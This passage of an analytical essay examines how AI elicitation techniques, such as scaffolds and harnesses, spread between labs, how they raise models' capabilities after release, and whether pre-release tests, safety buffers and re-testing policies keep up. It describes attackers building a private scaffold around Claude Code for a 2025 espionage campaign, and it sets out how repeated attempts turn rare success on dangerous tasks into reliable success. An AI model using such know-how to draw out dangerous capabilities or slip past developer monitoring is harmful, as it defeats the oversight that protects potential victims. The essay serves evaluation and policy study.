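The table can't include techniques that laboratories have kept secret, so it is bound to make copying look faster than it is.

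The error could be large. Suppose a laboratory discovers ten techniques. It announces seven, which rivals copy in two weeks, and keeps three secret for two years. An outsider sees only the seven and concludes that the copying lag is two weeks, but the average over all ten is more than seven months. If the laboratory chose to hide its three most valuable techniques, even that average understates how much it gained from secrecy.

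There are signs that hidden techniques exist. A version of this table made in early 2025 would have missed AlphaEvolve, which was then secret, and one made before the Claude Code leak would have missed that tool's unreleased features. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that the company has information it expects would speed up its competitors. This evidence doesn't show how many hidden techniques there are or how useful they are. Most might be minor, or other laboratories might have found them independently and also kept them secret.

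Two other biases make copying look faster than it is. Developers announce copies that work and rarely mention the ones they abandoned. The lags also usually run from the original's announcement to the copy's first version, which may need months more work to be as good. Chain of thought, which has the longest lag in the table, is a partial exception because Christiano's account goes back to the first users.

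However, the date of the first public copy can overstate how long rivals took, because they may start using a technique without telling anyone. A competitor of Google, for example, could have had its own version of AlphaEvolve in 2024.

A confidential, dated record could settle how quickly rivals copy new techniques. Each leading laboratory would tell an outside auditor when a new technique first worked, which model it ran on and how much it improved the score on a named test. The auditor would keep the method secret and publish only the dates and the size of the gain. Other laboratories would tell the same auditor when they had recovered, say, 90% of that gain on a comparable model, whether or not they announced it. If a technique was still secret, the record would count its age so far as a minimum, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a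 trial ends.

METR's study of Anthropic shows that a laboratory will sometimes let outsiders see data of this kind, although the redactions suggest that it would resist publishing much. The optimists' premise that techniques spread quickly would be well supported if the data showed that rivals usually had even the unannounced ones within a few weeks. But if rivals took years to acquire a few valuable techniques, Kokotajlo's scenario of a laboratory that hoards them would seem much more realistic, however quickly everyone copied the rest.

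## Whether one technique helps every lab's model

The claim that shared techniques give nobody a lasting lead depends on how much each laboratory gains from them, as well as how quickly rivals can copy them. Two scaffolds from 2025 are the best evidence for this claim. Neither requires retraining, and both worked on models from several companies.

### A pipeline for Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad asks school students to write complete proofs for six very hard problems. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) describe a scaffold for these problems that uses only prompts, without web search, code or other tools. It has six steps:

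1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all and tells the model to give a partial result if it can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. A different prompt has the model grade the proof line by line. It lists each fault as either a "critical error", which breaks the argument, or a "justification gap".
4. The model can check this list and delete mistaken complaints.
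5. The model corrects the proof, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five separate checks, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The technique works partly because a single request doesn't let the model think for long enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Each further step let it use up to that many again. Other companies' models had similar limits.

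| Model | Developer | Score without the pipeline | Problems solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |

Grok-4 scored 17 points below GPT-5 without the pipeline and matched it with the pipeline, but a test of six problems is too small to show whether the models had become equally capable. Comparing scores with and without the pipeline also isn't quite fair. The scores without it come from MathArena, an independent evaluator, which had each model write 32 solutions and pick its best. Huang and Yang ran their pipeline repeatedly to get a correct solution, so some of the gain may come from extra computing.

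MathArena later tested the pipeline on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. The pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human contestants. This makes the gain believable for Gemini, but the result doesn't cover the other two models.

### Poetiq's puzzle solver

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The start-up Poetiq built a scaffold that has a model propose a solution, then criticise, refine and verify it before submitting an answer. The puzzles suit this loop because the solver can check a proposed rule against the examples.

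Poetiq's scaffold scored 54% with Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, while Google reported 31.1% for the model alone. According to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*, the scaffold needs no retraining and adapts to a new model within hours. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq also used it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. With xAI's cheap Grok 4 Fast, it was about as accurate as far more expensive models, and with an open-weight OpenAI model, it cost less than a cent per puzzle.

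This is good evidence that the scaffold runs on many companies' models, but not that it helps them all equally. Showing that would require each model's score with and without the scaffold. The scaffold's advantage was also brief. IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 17.6% and its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 54.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro was released the same month as Poetiq's result.

### Equal and unequal gains

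Suppose laboratory A's best model has 100 units of effective training compute and laboratory B's has 50, so A leads by a factor of 2. A technique that both laboratories can use may then have any of three effects:

| Who gains more | A's gain | B's gain | A afterwards | B afterwards | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| The weaker model | 2 | 4 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
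| The stronger model | 6 | 2 | 600 | 100 | 6 |

Both labs improve in every row, but A's lead stays the same when the gains are equal, disappears when the weaker model gains more, and triples when the stronger model gains more.

Researchers almost never measure these gains in compute. They report test scores, and whether a weaker model seems to gain more than a stronger one can depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting score. In *Self-Harness* (2026), models revised their own harnesses for a test of command-line work. On tasks not used in the revisions, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 23.8% to 38.1% and the stronger GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. Both gained about 14 points, but this was a 60% improvement for Qwen and 33% for GLM.

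Easy tests make weak models seem to gain more. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard for fixing bugs in real software, models from six companies score between 93.4% and 97% in the same minimal harness. The best model can gain only three more points from any new harness, while a weak model could gain fifty.

### Harness rankings that change with the model

ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Medium article, provides evidence that gains are unequal. It describes an experiment that ran models in ten coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult test of software repair. Depending on the harness, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved between 23.2% and 52.4% of the tasks, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a much smaller model, solved between 15.2% and 36.0%.

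Each model's best score is more than twice its worst, so the two models seem about equally sensitive to the harness. But they did well in different harnesses. The correlation between the two harness rankings was −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. A laboratory that copied its rival's best harness might therefore have gained little.

ClawBeat doesn't name the study behind these figures, so they deserve some caution. If the correlation compares two lists of ten harnesses, its rough 95% interval is about −0.7 to 0.6, so the lists could still agree a fair amount. The lowest score in each range may also reflect a badly connected harness more than a bad technique. In another test ClawBeat mentions, GLM 5.1 scored 19.1% when a minimal adapter connected the OpenClaw harness to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists a self-reported score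 of 62.1% for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark, ten points above the best result in the ten-harness experiment.

Other comparisons find more agreement across models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran seven harnesses on three models, and the Hermes Agent harness came first with all three. Its lead over one other harness was 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI harness was best for two models and OpenCode for two others.

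Much of this reshuffling could be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Unlike most such studies, it also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. On a larger set of 447 tasks, scores differed by at most 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model.

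Liu and Han did find a few real differences between harnesses, but which harness did better depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

Small models can differ even more in how a change of harness affects them. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with Google's Gemma on about 412 tasks. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent, a fuller harness, raised the number of tasks gpt-oss solved from 2 to 59 but lowered Gemma's from 94 to 49.

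A likely explanation is that a model does best with the kind of tools it saw in training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without such training varied far less. If labs increasingly train their models for their own harnesses, a rival that copies the harness will gain less from it.

The problem also appears outside coding. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five harnesses. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. But one Qwen model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer and in 82.1% when the model had to search for the rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well in all five. The evidence that the harness's effect differs between models falls just short of the usual standard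 for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

### Single improvements carry over better

A harness combines dozens of design choices, and a rival lab doesn't have to copy them all. Individual choices seem to transfer between models better than whole harnesses do.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a new way of deciding what a model keeps in a context window of only 20,480 tokens. On 169 repair tasks, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Lewis then applied the same change, without adjustment, to three other models with different designs, and all three improved. But the change helped mainly because the window was so small. With a much larger window, it made little difference on the same kind of task.

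Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They used ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a whole program from scratch. They tested the study's strongest models from two rival Chinese companies, Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek).

| Change to the harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
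| Helper agents designed for the task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Special tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Compressing the record of earlier work | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The components that helped DeepSeek also helped Qwen by a similar amount, and the harmful ones harmed both models. This is probably the best evidence for equal gains, because the two models were already close. Qwen was 2.3 points behind DeepSeek in the minimal harness and 1.1 points behind with all the components. Testing whether one leading laboratory can pull away from the next requires comparing models this close, but most studies compare strong models with much weaker ones.

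### Weaker models and routine repairs

Elaborate harnesses seem to help weaker models most on routine software repair. Hu and colleagues found in leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified that the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

They then ran ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode hardly helped the old DeepSeek-R1, helped the models in the middle more, and added only 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model may need some ability before it can use a complicated harness, and may need the harness less once it is very good. With 300 tasks, though, the difference between 6 points and 2.7 could easily be noise.

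Ramp, a company that sells finance software, made a comparison that people often cite for the same pattern. It ran each model in its developer's own harness and in a generic one that offered only a command line. InstaLILY, another software company, says Ramp built its private test from its own code, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reproduced the largest and smallest losses and added each model's score on a general index of ability:

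| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two strongest models here lost almost nothing, and three weaker ones lost nine or ten points. But across all 13 models that micjm plotted, ability accounted for only about 30% of the variation in losses, with a p-value of 0.051. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra lost nine points more than Muse Wonder, though their ability scores are nearly the same.

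Ramp's test also didn't apply one technique to every model, because each developer's own harness is a different program. Opus 5.5 may do without Anthropic's harness because the model is strong, or because the harness added little for this kind of work. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra may depend more on tools that OpenAI trained them to use.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it ran every model in both a simple loop and a harness made by Ramp. Only Grok-4.5 clearly benefited from Ramp's harness, rising from 40.8% to 48.3% on accounting tasks. Claude Fable 5 lost 0.8 points. A low starting score alone doesn't explain Grok-4.5's gain, because GLM-5.2 started just ahead of it and changed by less than a point.

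*Harness-Bench* (2026) found that whether weaker models' scores varied more from harness to harness depended on how success was measured. On one measure, they varied much more (a correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation). When only full-credit answers counted, the pattern disappeared (a correlation of +0.16).

Even if weaker models gain more, the labs' relative positions may barely change. A company usually sells both strong and weak models, so a harness that improves GPT-6 Luna mostly brings it closer to OpenAI's own better models. The bigger effect is that more people can do a given task cheaply. The harnesses that Qian and colleagues had strong models write for weaker ones are another example, since ordinary code replaced much of the models' reasoning.

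### Stronger models and open-ended work

On longer and less defined tasks, by contrast, stronger models seem to benefit more. When Hu and colleagues ran the same ten models on ProgramBench, OpenCode didn't help weaker models more than strong ones, and only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with it. On GitTaskBench, where a model must plan how to use an existing code project, only the fairly strong models and above in each family benefited. These samples were small (70 and 54 tasks), but there is a plausible explanation. A harness that offers planning and helper agents is useful only to a model that can decide when to use them.

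Step-by-step prompting showed the same pattern in 2022, when small models hardly gained from it. Huang and Yang's pipeline may also favour strong models, since a model has to recognise a faulty proof before it can repair it. All three models they tested were among the best available, so their results don't show whether the pipeline helps weaker models.

The gap can become very large when models have to build their own harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* using ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals players must discover by experimenting. Scores go up to 100, and players earn more by completing levels in few moves compared with humans.

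Each model wrote a complete harness, played five development games through it, and received a record of the games. It then revised the harness, played again, and revised it once more, with no human help. Lehmann and Vahdati tested each of the three versions on twenty other games. They repeated the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 sequences and 2,025 game evaluations.

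The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect there could be zero or a useful gain. Fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved on the unseen games and twelve got worse. Some changes were much too large to be noise. One harness built by GPT-5.6 Sol went from 20 to 54, and repeated tests confirmed a large gain.

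The 2.80-point average measures how well a harness tuned on some games works on others. A smaller test in the same study is more relevant to whether one laboratory's harness works on another's model. In that test, a high score required both a good harness and a good player. Lehmann and Vahdati gave harnesses built by Sol to two weaker OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. The weaker models scored only 1 to 6 points more than with their own harnesses, and 19 to 26 points less than Sol did with the same software. Sol scored about 25 points less with harnesses built by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own.

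The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better at the whole task. The final harnesses it built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6, while Sonnet's stayed below 1. If laboratories leave more harness design to their models, the laboratory with the best model may also get the best harness, though it could still publish or leak it.

Humans can narrow this gap. Lehmann and Vahdati report that Tycho, a harness that people helped to develop, scored 100 on every public game with both OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5. Once Tycho existed, the two rival labs' models seemed able to use it equally well, though a test with a maximum score of 100 could hide a difference between them.

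### How to measure the gains properly

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would answer the question directly. It would take a few techniques of different kinds, such as a checking loop, a set of file tools and a system of helper agents, and freeze each before testing. Each would run on the best model from three laboratories and on one weaker model from each. The tasks would have to be private and hard enough that the best model still failed about half of them. For a technique that raises model A's score from a₀ to a₁ and model B's from b₀ to b₁, the result to report is

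difference in gains = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀).

Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two harnesses. Comparing a technique's gains on two models combines the random errors of both gains, so they would have to differ by about 7 points to be equally easy to detect. Running six models on 445 tasks, with each of three techniques and with none, three times each, would take about 32,000 attempts. Vals AI lists prices from $0.10 to $2.05 per attempt for leading models in a simple harness, so the experiment might cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, or much more for techniques that call the model many times.

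All the models would also need the same budget, because a technique could raise two models' scores equally and still favour the laboratory that pays less for each answer. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest on some models, but three to four times as much on another.

Testers would then convert the scores into compute-equivalent gains by running the same tasks on several models of known training compute from each lab.

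Finally, engineers who know each model would get two weeks to adapt the techniques to it, and the testers would run everything again. Real rivals would also adapt the techniques, and a small fix, such as continuing an answer after it hits a length limit, can recover several points. If the differences disappeared, a poor fit would only add two weeks to the copying lag. If they remained, publishing a technique would not be enough to share its benefits equally.

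## How much warning there is before a gain arrives

A technique that makes everyone's models more capable does less harm if people know it is coming. Developers can add safeguards before they need them, and governments can warn the organisations most likely to come under attack. Much of the warning now comes from tests that developers run before releasing a model.

### What a test before release can miss

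Let K(t) be the set of elicitation techniques that anyone knows at time t. The most that people can then get out of a fixed model is

c(t) = the model's highest score with any technique in K(t).

People rarely forget a useful technique, so K(t) grows over time, and c(t) can rise but not fall. A thorough test on the release date measures c on that day. The model may stay in use for years, and any later rise in c comes from an overhang, which is capability the model already had but nobody had yet drawn out. OpenAI similarly describes one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

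Users also put in far more work than testers. Suppose ten people test a model for three weeks, and ten thousand people then build products on it for a year. The testers contribute 30 person-weeks and the users 520,000. Most users aren't looking for dangerous abilities, but any better way they find to run long tasks also helps with dangerous tasks.

Tests can miss even well-known techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its public log of safety policy changes that some of its tests had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting" (Anthropic, 2026). Best-of-N means generating several answers and keeping the best. Google researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting more than two and a half years earlier. Anthropic thought the omissions had probably made little difference, and it began tracking such gaps.

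Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a particular kind of attacker, with a given budget, could get out of a model in a given time, instead of trying to find the model's absolute limit. This is easier to test, but the answer for the next two years still depends on techniques nobody has found yet.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that separated the gains a developer makes after the main stage of training from those that outsiders add later. The researchers gave agents 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions using a browser. They hadn't used any of these tasks to develop the agents.

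After its main training, but before OpenAI had taught it to follow instructions, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold that could only run system commands and Python code. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% in the same scaffold.

METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and by adjusting the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model generated eight actions at each step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, selected one. The score rose to 38%.

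OpenAI's further training added about 25 points, roughly as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own additions raised the score by only 8 points. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect of those additions could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points.

This result is fairly reassuring because the larger gain came from the developer, who can test the finished model before anyone else uses it, and outsiders found it hard to add much. METR drew that conclusion cautiously and still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out several obvious techniques. It also hadn't chosen the tasks to represent dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to bring out. Finally, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the early version of GPT-4,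 so OpenAI's share of the gain may look larger than it was.

The result is also old. METR found that scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, the most it allowed. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, however, GPT-5.3 Codex was still improving between two million and ten million tokens. Recent harness studies, such as those by Hu and colleagues and by Liu and Han, start from finished models, so they can't separate the developer's gains from everyone else's. To repeat METR's experiment on a 2026 model, researchers would need its developer to share a version from before its later training.

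### A forecast of tenfold growth a year

Also in March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate. They wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. The risk of releasing a model's weights, or of having them stolen, depends on what people will later be able to do with them.

One analysis took the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected, added some techniques, and adjusted each figure to a guess at the technique's value on an average task. For example, a web-browsing tool worth about 20 on question answering counted as 8, because it helps less with other work. By late 2023, the running totals for the five kinds of technique were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds, 161 for ways of choosing among answers, and 169 for fine-tuning on better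 data.

Multiplying the five totals would give an absurd gain of about 860 million, because techniques overlap. Lifland and colleagues therefore counted the largest total in full and gave each of the others less weight:

total gain = C₁ × C₂^M × C₃^(M²) × C₄^(M³) × C₅^(M⁴)

Here C₁ is the largest total, C₅ is the smallest, and M is a constant between 0 and 1, set at 0.6 largely by judgement. This gives about 45,000 for late 2023. The line fitted through the totals over time rose about tenfold a year.

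Growth depends heavily on the choice of M, ranging from about fourfold a year at 0.3 to about fortyfold at 0.8. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and parts of their draft are unresolved. For instance, its total for fine-tuning rises from 30 to 134, but no technique accounts for the increase.

Most of the 45,000 also comes from methods other than prompting and scaffolds. With only those two, the same formula gives 45 × 44^0.6, or about 440. That figure was 26 in May 2020, when few-shot prompting was the only technique on the list, so it slightly more than doubled each year on average.

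A bigger problem is that the forecast doesn't follow any one model. After a release, we need to know how much more people can get out of that model as they find new techniques, but the data come from whichever models researchers happened to use. A fixed model probably gains less and less over time. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so a fixed model's gains must have a ceiling on some tasks. They recommend experiments that hold the model fixed and track its scores directly, without converting them into compute.

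### Why scaffolds are harder to forecast than computing power

Gains from inference compute are easier to forecast because testers can increase the compute step by step and plot the results. In the Lyptus Research tests, five times as many tokens let GPT-5.3 Codex handle tasks 3.4 times as long. If that held for another fivefold increase, to 50 million tokens, the model could handle tasks that take a person about 36 hours. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, but the forecast is specific enough for a developer to check by paying for the extra tokens.

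Scaffolds have no comparable quantity to increase. LATS isn't a scaled-up version of Reflexion, and nobody could have found it by extrapolating from earlier scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues note that researchers can still measure how much particular scaffolds add, but an average can mislead. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment with video games, the average gain was 2.8 points, but one harness rose from 20 points to 54.

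A new scaffold can also invalidate a forecast of how much extra computing power will help. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so anyone extrapolating from them would have concluded that a larger token budget was useless. If someone then finds a scaffold that makes good use of more tokens, all the extra computing power users can already afford becomes useful at once.

### Safety buffers

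Since nobody can list future techniques, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, a margin that triggers protective measures while a model still tests as safe. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and considered the model over the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

A low pass mark makes sense because a user can often turn occasional success into regular success by trying again. If a model succeeds on one in ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. The user then only has to recognise which attempt worked.

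The right size for a buffer depends on how fast gains accumulate and how long the buffer has to last. If new techniques multiply a model's effective training compute by r each year, and the next test is T years away, the buffer B has to satisfy

B ≥ r^T.

Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer. The table shows how long that buffer would last for a fixed model at the growth rates Lifland and colleagues get from different values of M.

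| Value of M | Growth per year | Gain in 3 months | Gain in 6 months | Sixfold buffer runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 1.4 | 2.0 | 16 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 1.6 | 2.5 | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | just under 6 months |

At the central estimate, a sixfold buffer would be enough for a company that tests its models every six months. But an average rate doesn't show sudden jumps. The value of few-shot prompting, for example, varied enormously from test to test. Depending on the task, a technique like that could use up the whole buffer on the day someone publishes it, or leave most of it.

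Anthropic couldn't tell whether it had such a buffer. In its October 2024 review, it reported that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish a buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It relied on observation and rough estimates, and judged that this posed little risk at the time.

A model released with open weights needs a far larger buffer than a closed one, because the buffer has to last for as long as anyone uses the weights. A closed model's buffer has to last only until the next test, when the developer can still add safeguards. Over three years, fourfold annual growth would require a 64-fold buffer and tenfold annual growth a 1,000-fold buffer, unless the model reached its ceiling first. A developer that insisted on buffers this large could release only models far behind the frontier.

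### Re-testing models that are already in use

More frequent tests allow a smaller buffer. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools, as well as after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. One round of tests had finished three days late while staff improved their elicitation, and Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the change, objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. ("RSP" stands for responsible scaling policy.)

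Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the six months were calendar time because the company had no way to measure how much elicitation had improved. Six months with little progress therefore counted the same as six months with a major discovery. The full assessment asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which leaves out the surprising advances that pessimists worry about.

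Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models. Anthropic will also publish an analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Neither condition mentions new elicitation techniques for older models.

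If someone found a much better scaffold for an existing model, the policy would apparently let Anthropic wait until its next regular report to disclose it. Each report has a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, so a discovery just after one cut-off could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic can act sooner, and its reports may include information from after the cut-off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, warns that capabilities relevant to misalignment might change suddenly with scale, but this warning is about larger models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

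Other companies seem to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI project, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54%.

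Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model hasn't changed. Their scores measure written promises, so a company may do either more or less than its score suggests.

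Some of these promises now have legal consequences. Goemans and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to monitor their models after release. Companies that sign the code must also give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. A court would have trouble finding a violation if the company had promised only to do what was "appropriate".

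A new technique could trigger a test. When someone publishes a scaffold that clearly improves a model on ordinary tasks, the developer could try it on a short set of dangerous tasks. The developer would repeat the full assessment if the result used up more than an agreed share of the buffer.

### Watching for new techniques

A rule like that depends on someone noticing the technique. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, research papers, GitHub, Reddit and X, and reassess their models when users find a better method. This takes little effort and would catch many gains, such as the one from Poetiq's puzzle solver, if developers judge methods by test scores rather than popularity.

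There may be little time to respond once a technique is public. Developers have copied well-described scaffolds within hours or weeks, and attackers could presumably do the same. A company might keep up with attackers if it tests its models within days of a publication, but it won't if it waits for a report every six months.

Some techniques never appear in public, so a developer can discover them only from how customers use its model. Davidson and colleagues suggest analysing users' inputs and the model's outputs, and restricting features or the number of requests if something looks dangerous. They think this could reduce the need for large buffers.

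Developers can't do that for open-weight models that people run elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could check their customers' identities, automatically scan a sample of activity, or look for unusual computing patterns. They see serious legal and commercial obstacles and doubt that misuse would stand out from other heavy use.

Governments are less able than developers to see a gain coming. Tracking AI chips may reveal a training run but, as Davidson and colleagues point out, not an improvement that needs little compute. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models after their release, though it doesn't always try to elicit their best performance.

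### Big Sleep and the 2025 espionage campaign

Google's Big Sleep agent found a previously unknown software flaw in 2024, a gain that was less sudden than it might seem. Google titled its announcement "From Naptime to Big Sleep", after an earlier project, and several other groups published similar systems in 2024 and 2025. Anyone who followed this work could see that such agents were coming, though not when one would first succeed. Google, a model developer, had also built the scaffold itself, so it was the first to know of the gain.

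There was less specific warning of the espionage campaign of autumn 2025. Claude Code had been on sale for months, but the attackers had no reason to publish the scaffold they built around it. Anthropic had foreseen this kind of misuse, but not when it would come or what the scaffold would look like. In May 2025, the company had listed the ability to automate sophisticated cyber attacks, including "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", among the capabilities that needed serious investigation, but it had not yet set a threshold at which stronger safeguards would apply.

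Anthropic was able to disrupt the campaign because the attackers depended on a model it controlled. If they had used an open-weight model, the first warning might have come from a victim.

These two cases don't show how often gains arrive unannounced. The public learned of each because a company chose to report it, and successful attacks that go unnoticed aren't reported.

### Whether techniques work badly first

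Gradualists such as Christiano reply that people get warning because someone tries each technique as soon as models can barely manage it, the first versions work badly, and everyone can watch them improve. AutoGPT and LangChain, which became popular before they were useful, fit this description.

METR's experiment supports him. METR tested an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and an agent based on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold on the same tasks with the same model. AutoGPT's fame therefore gave people time to think about autonomous agents while those agents could still do very little.

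But METR also concluded from this result that slight differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse, and small fixes can improve it a lot. The ReAct agent had performed very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that ran too long. A technique can look like a failure for months and then become useful after a minor fix, and the people who saw it fail may have stopped testing it by then.

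Early versions of a technique also give little warning if nobody measures them, as with the first step-by-step prompts, or if developers improve them in private. For example, Google was already using a version of AlphaEvolve when outsiders could read only about its forerunner.

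## Whether publishing techniques makes the world safer

Outsiders can learn from a technique's clumsy early versions only if someone tells them how well the technique works. In 2023 Christiano argued for sharing that information. He was writing for the evaluation team that later became METR, which was deciding how much to disclose about the agents it had tested.

### Christiano's case for sharing

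Christiano wanted the team to share its tasks, the agents' scores, and accounts of what the agents did well and badly. He would also have shared details of an agent's design if they were hard to separate from the results, even if the design was slightly better than the best then known. He guessed that better agents were good for safety on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up their development as a way to reduce risk.

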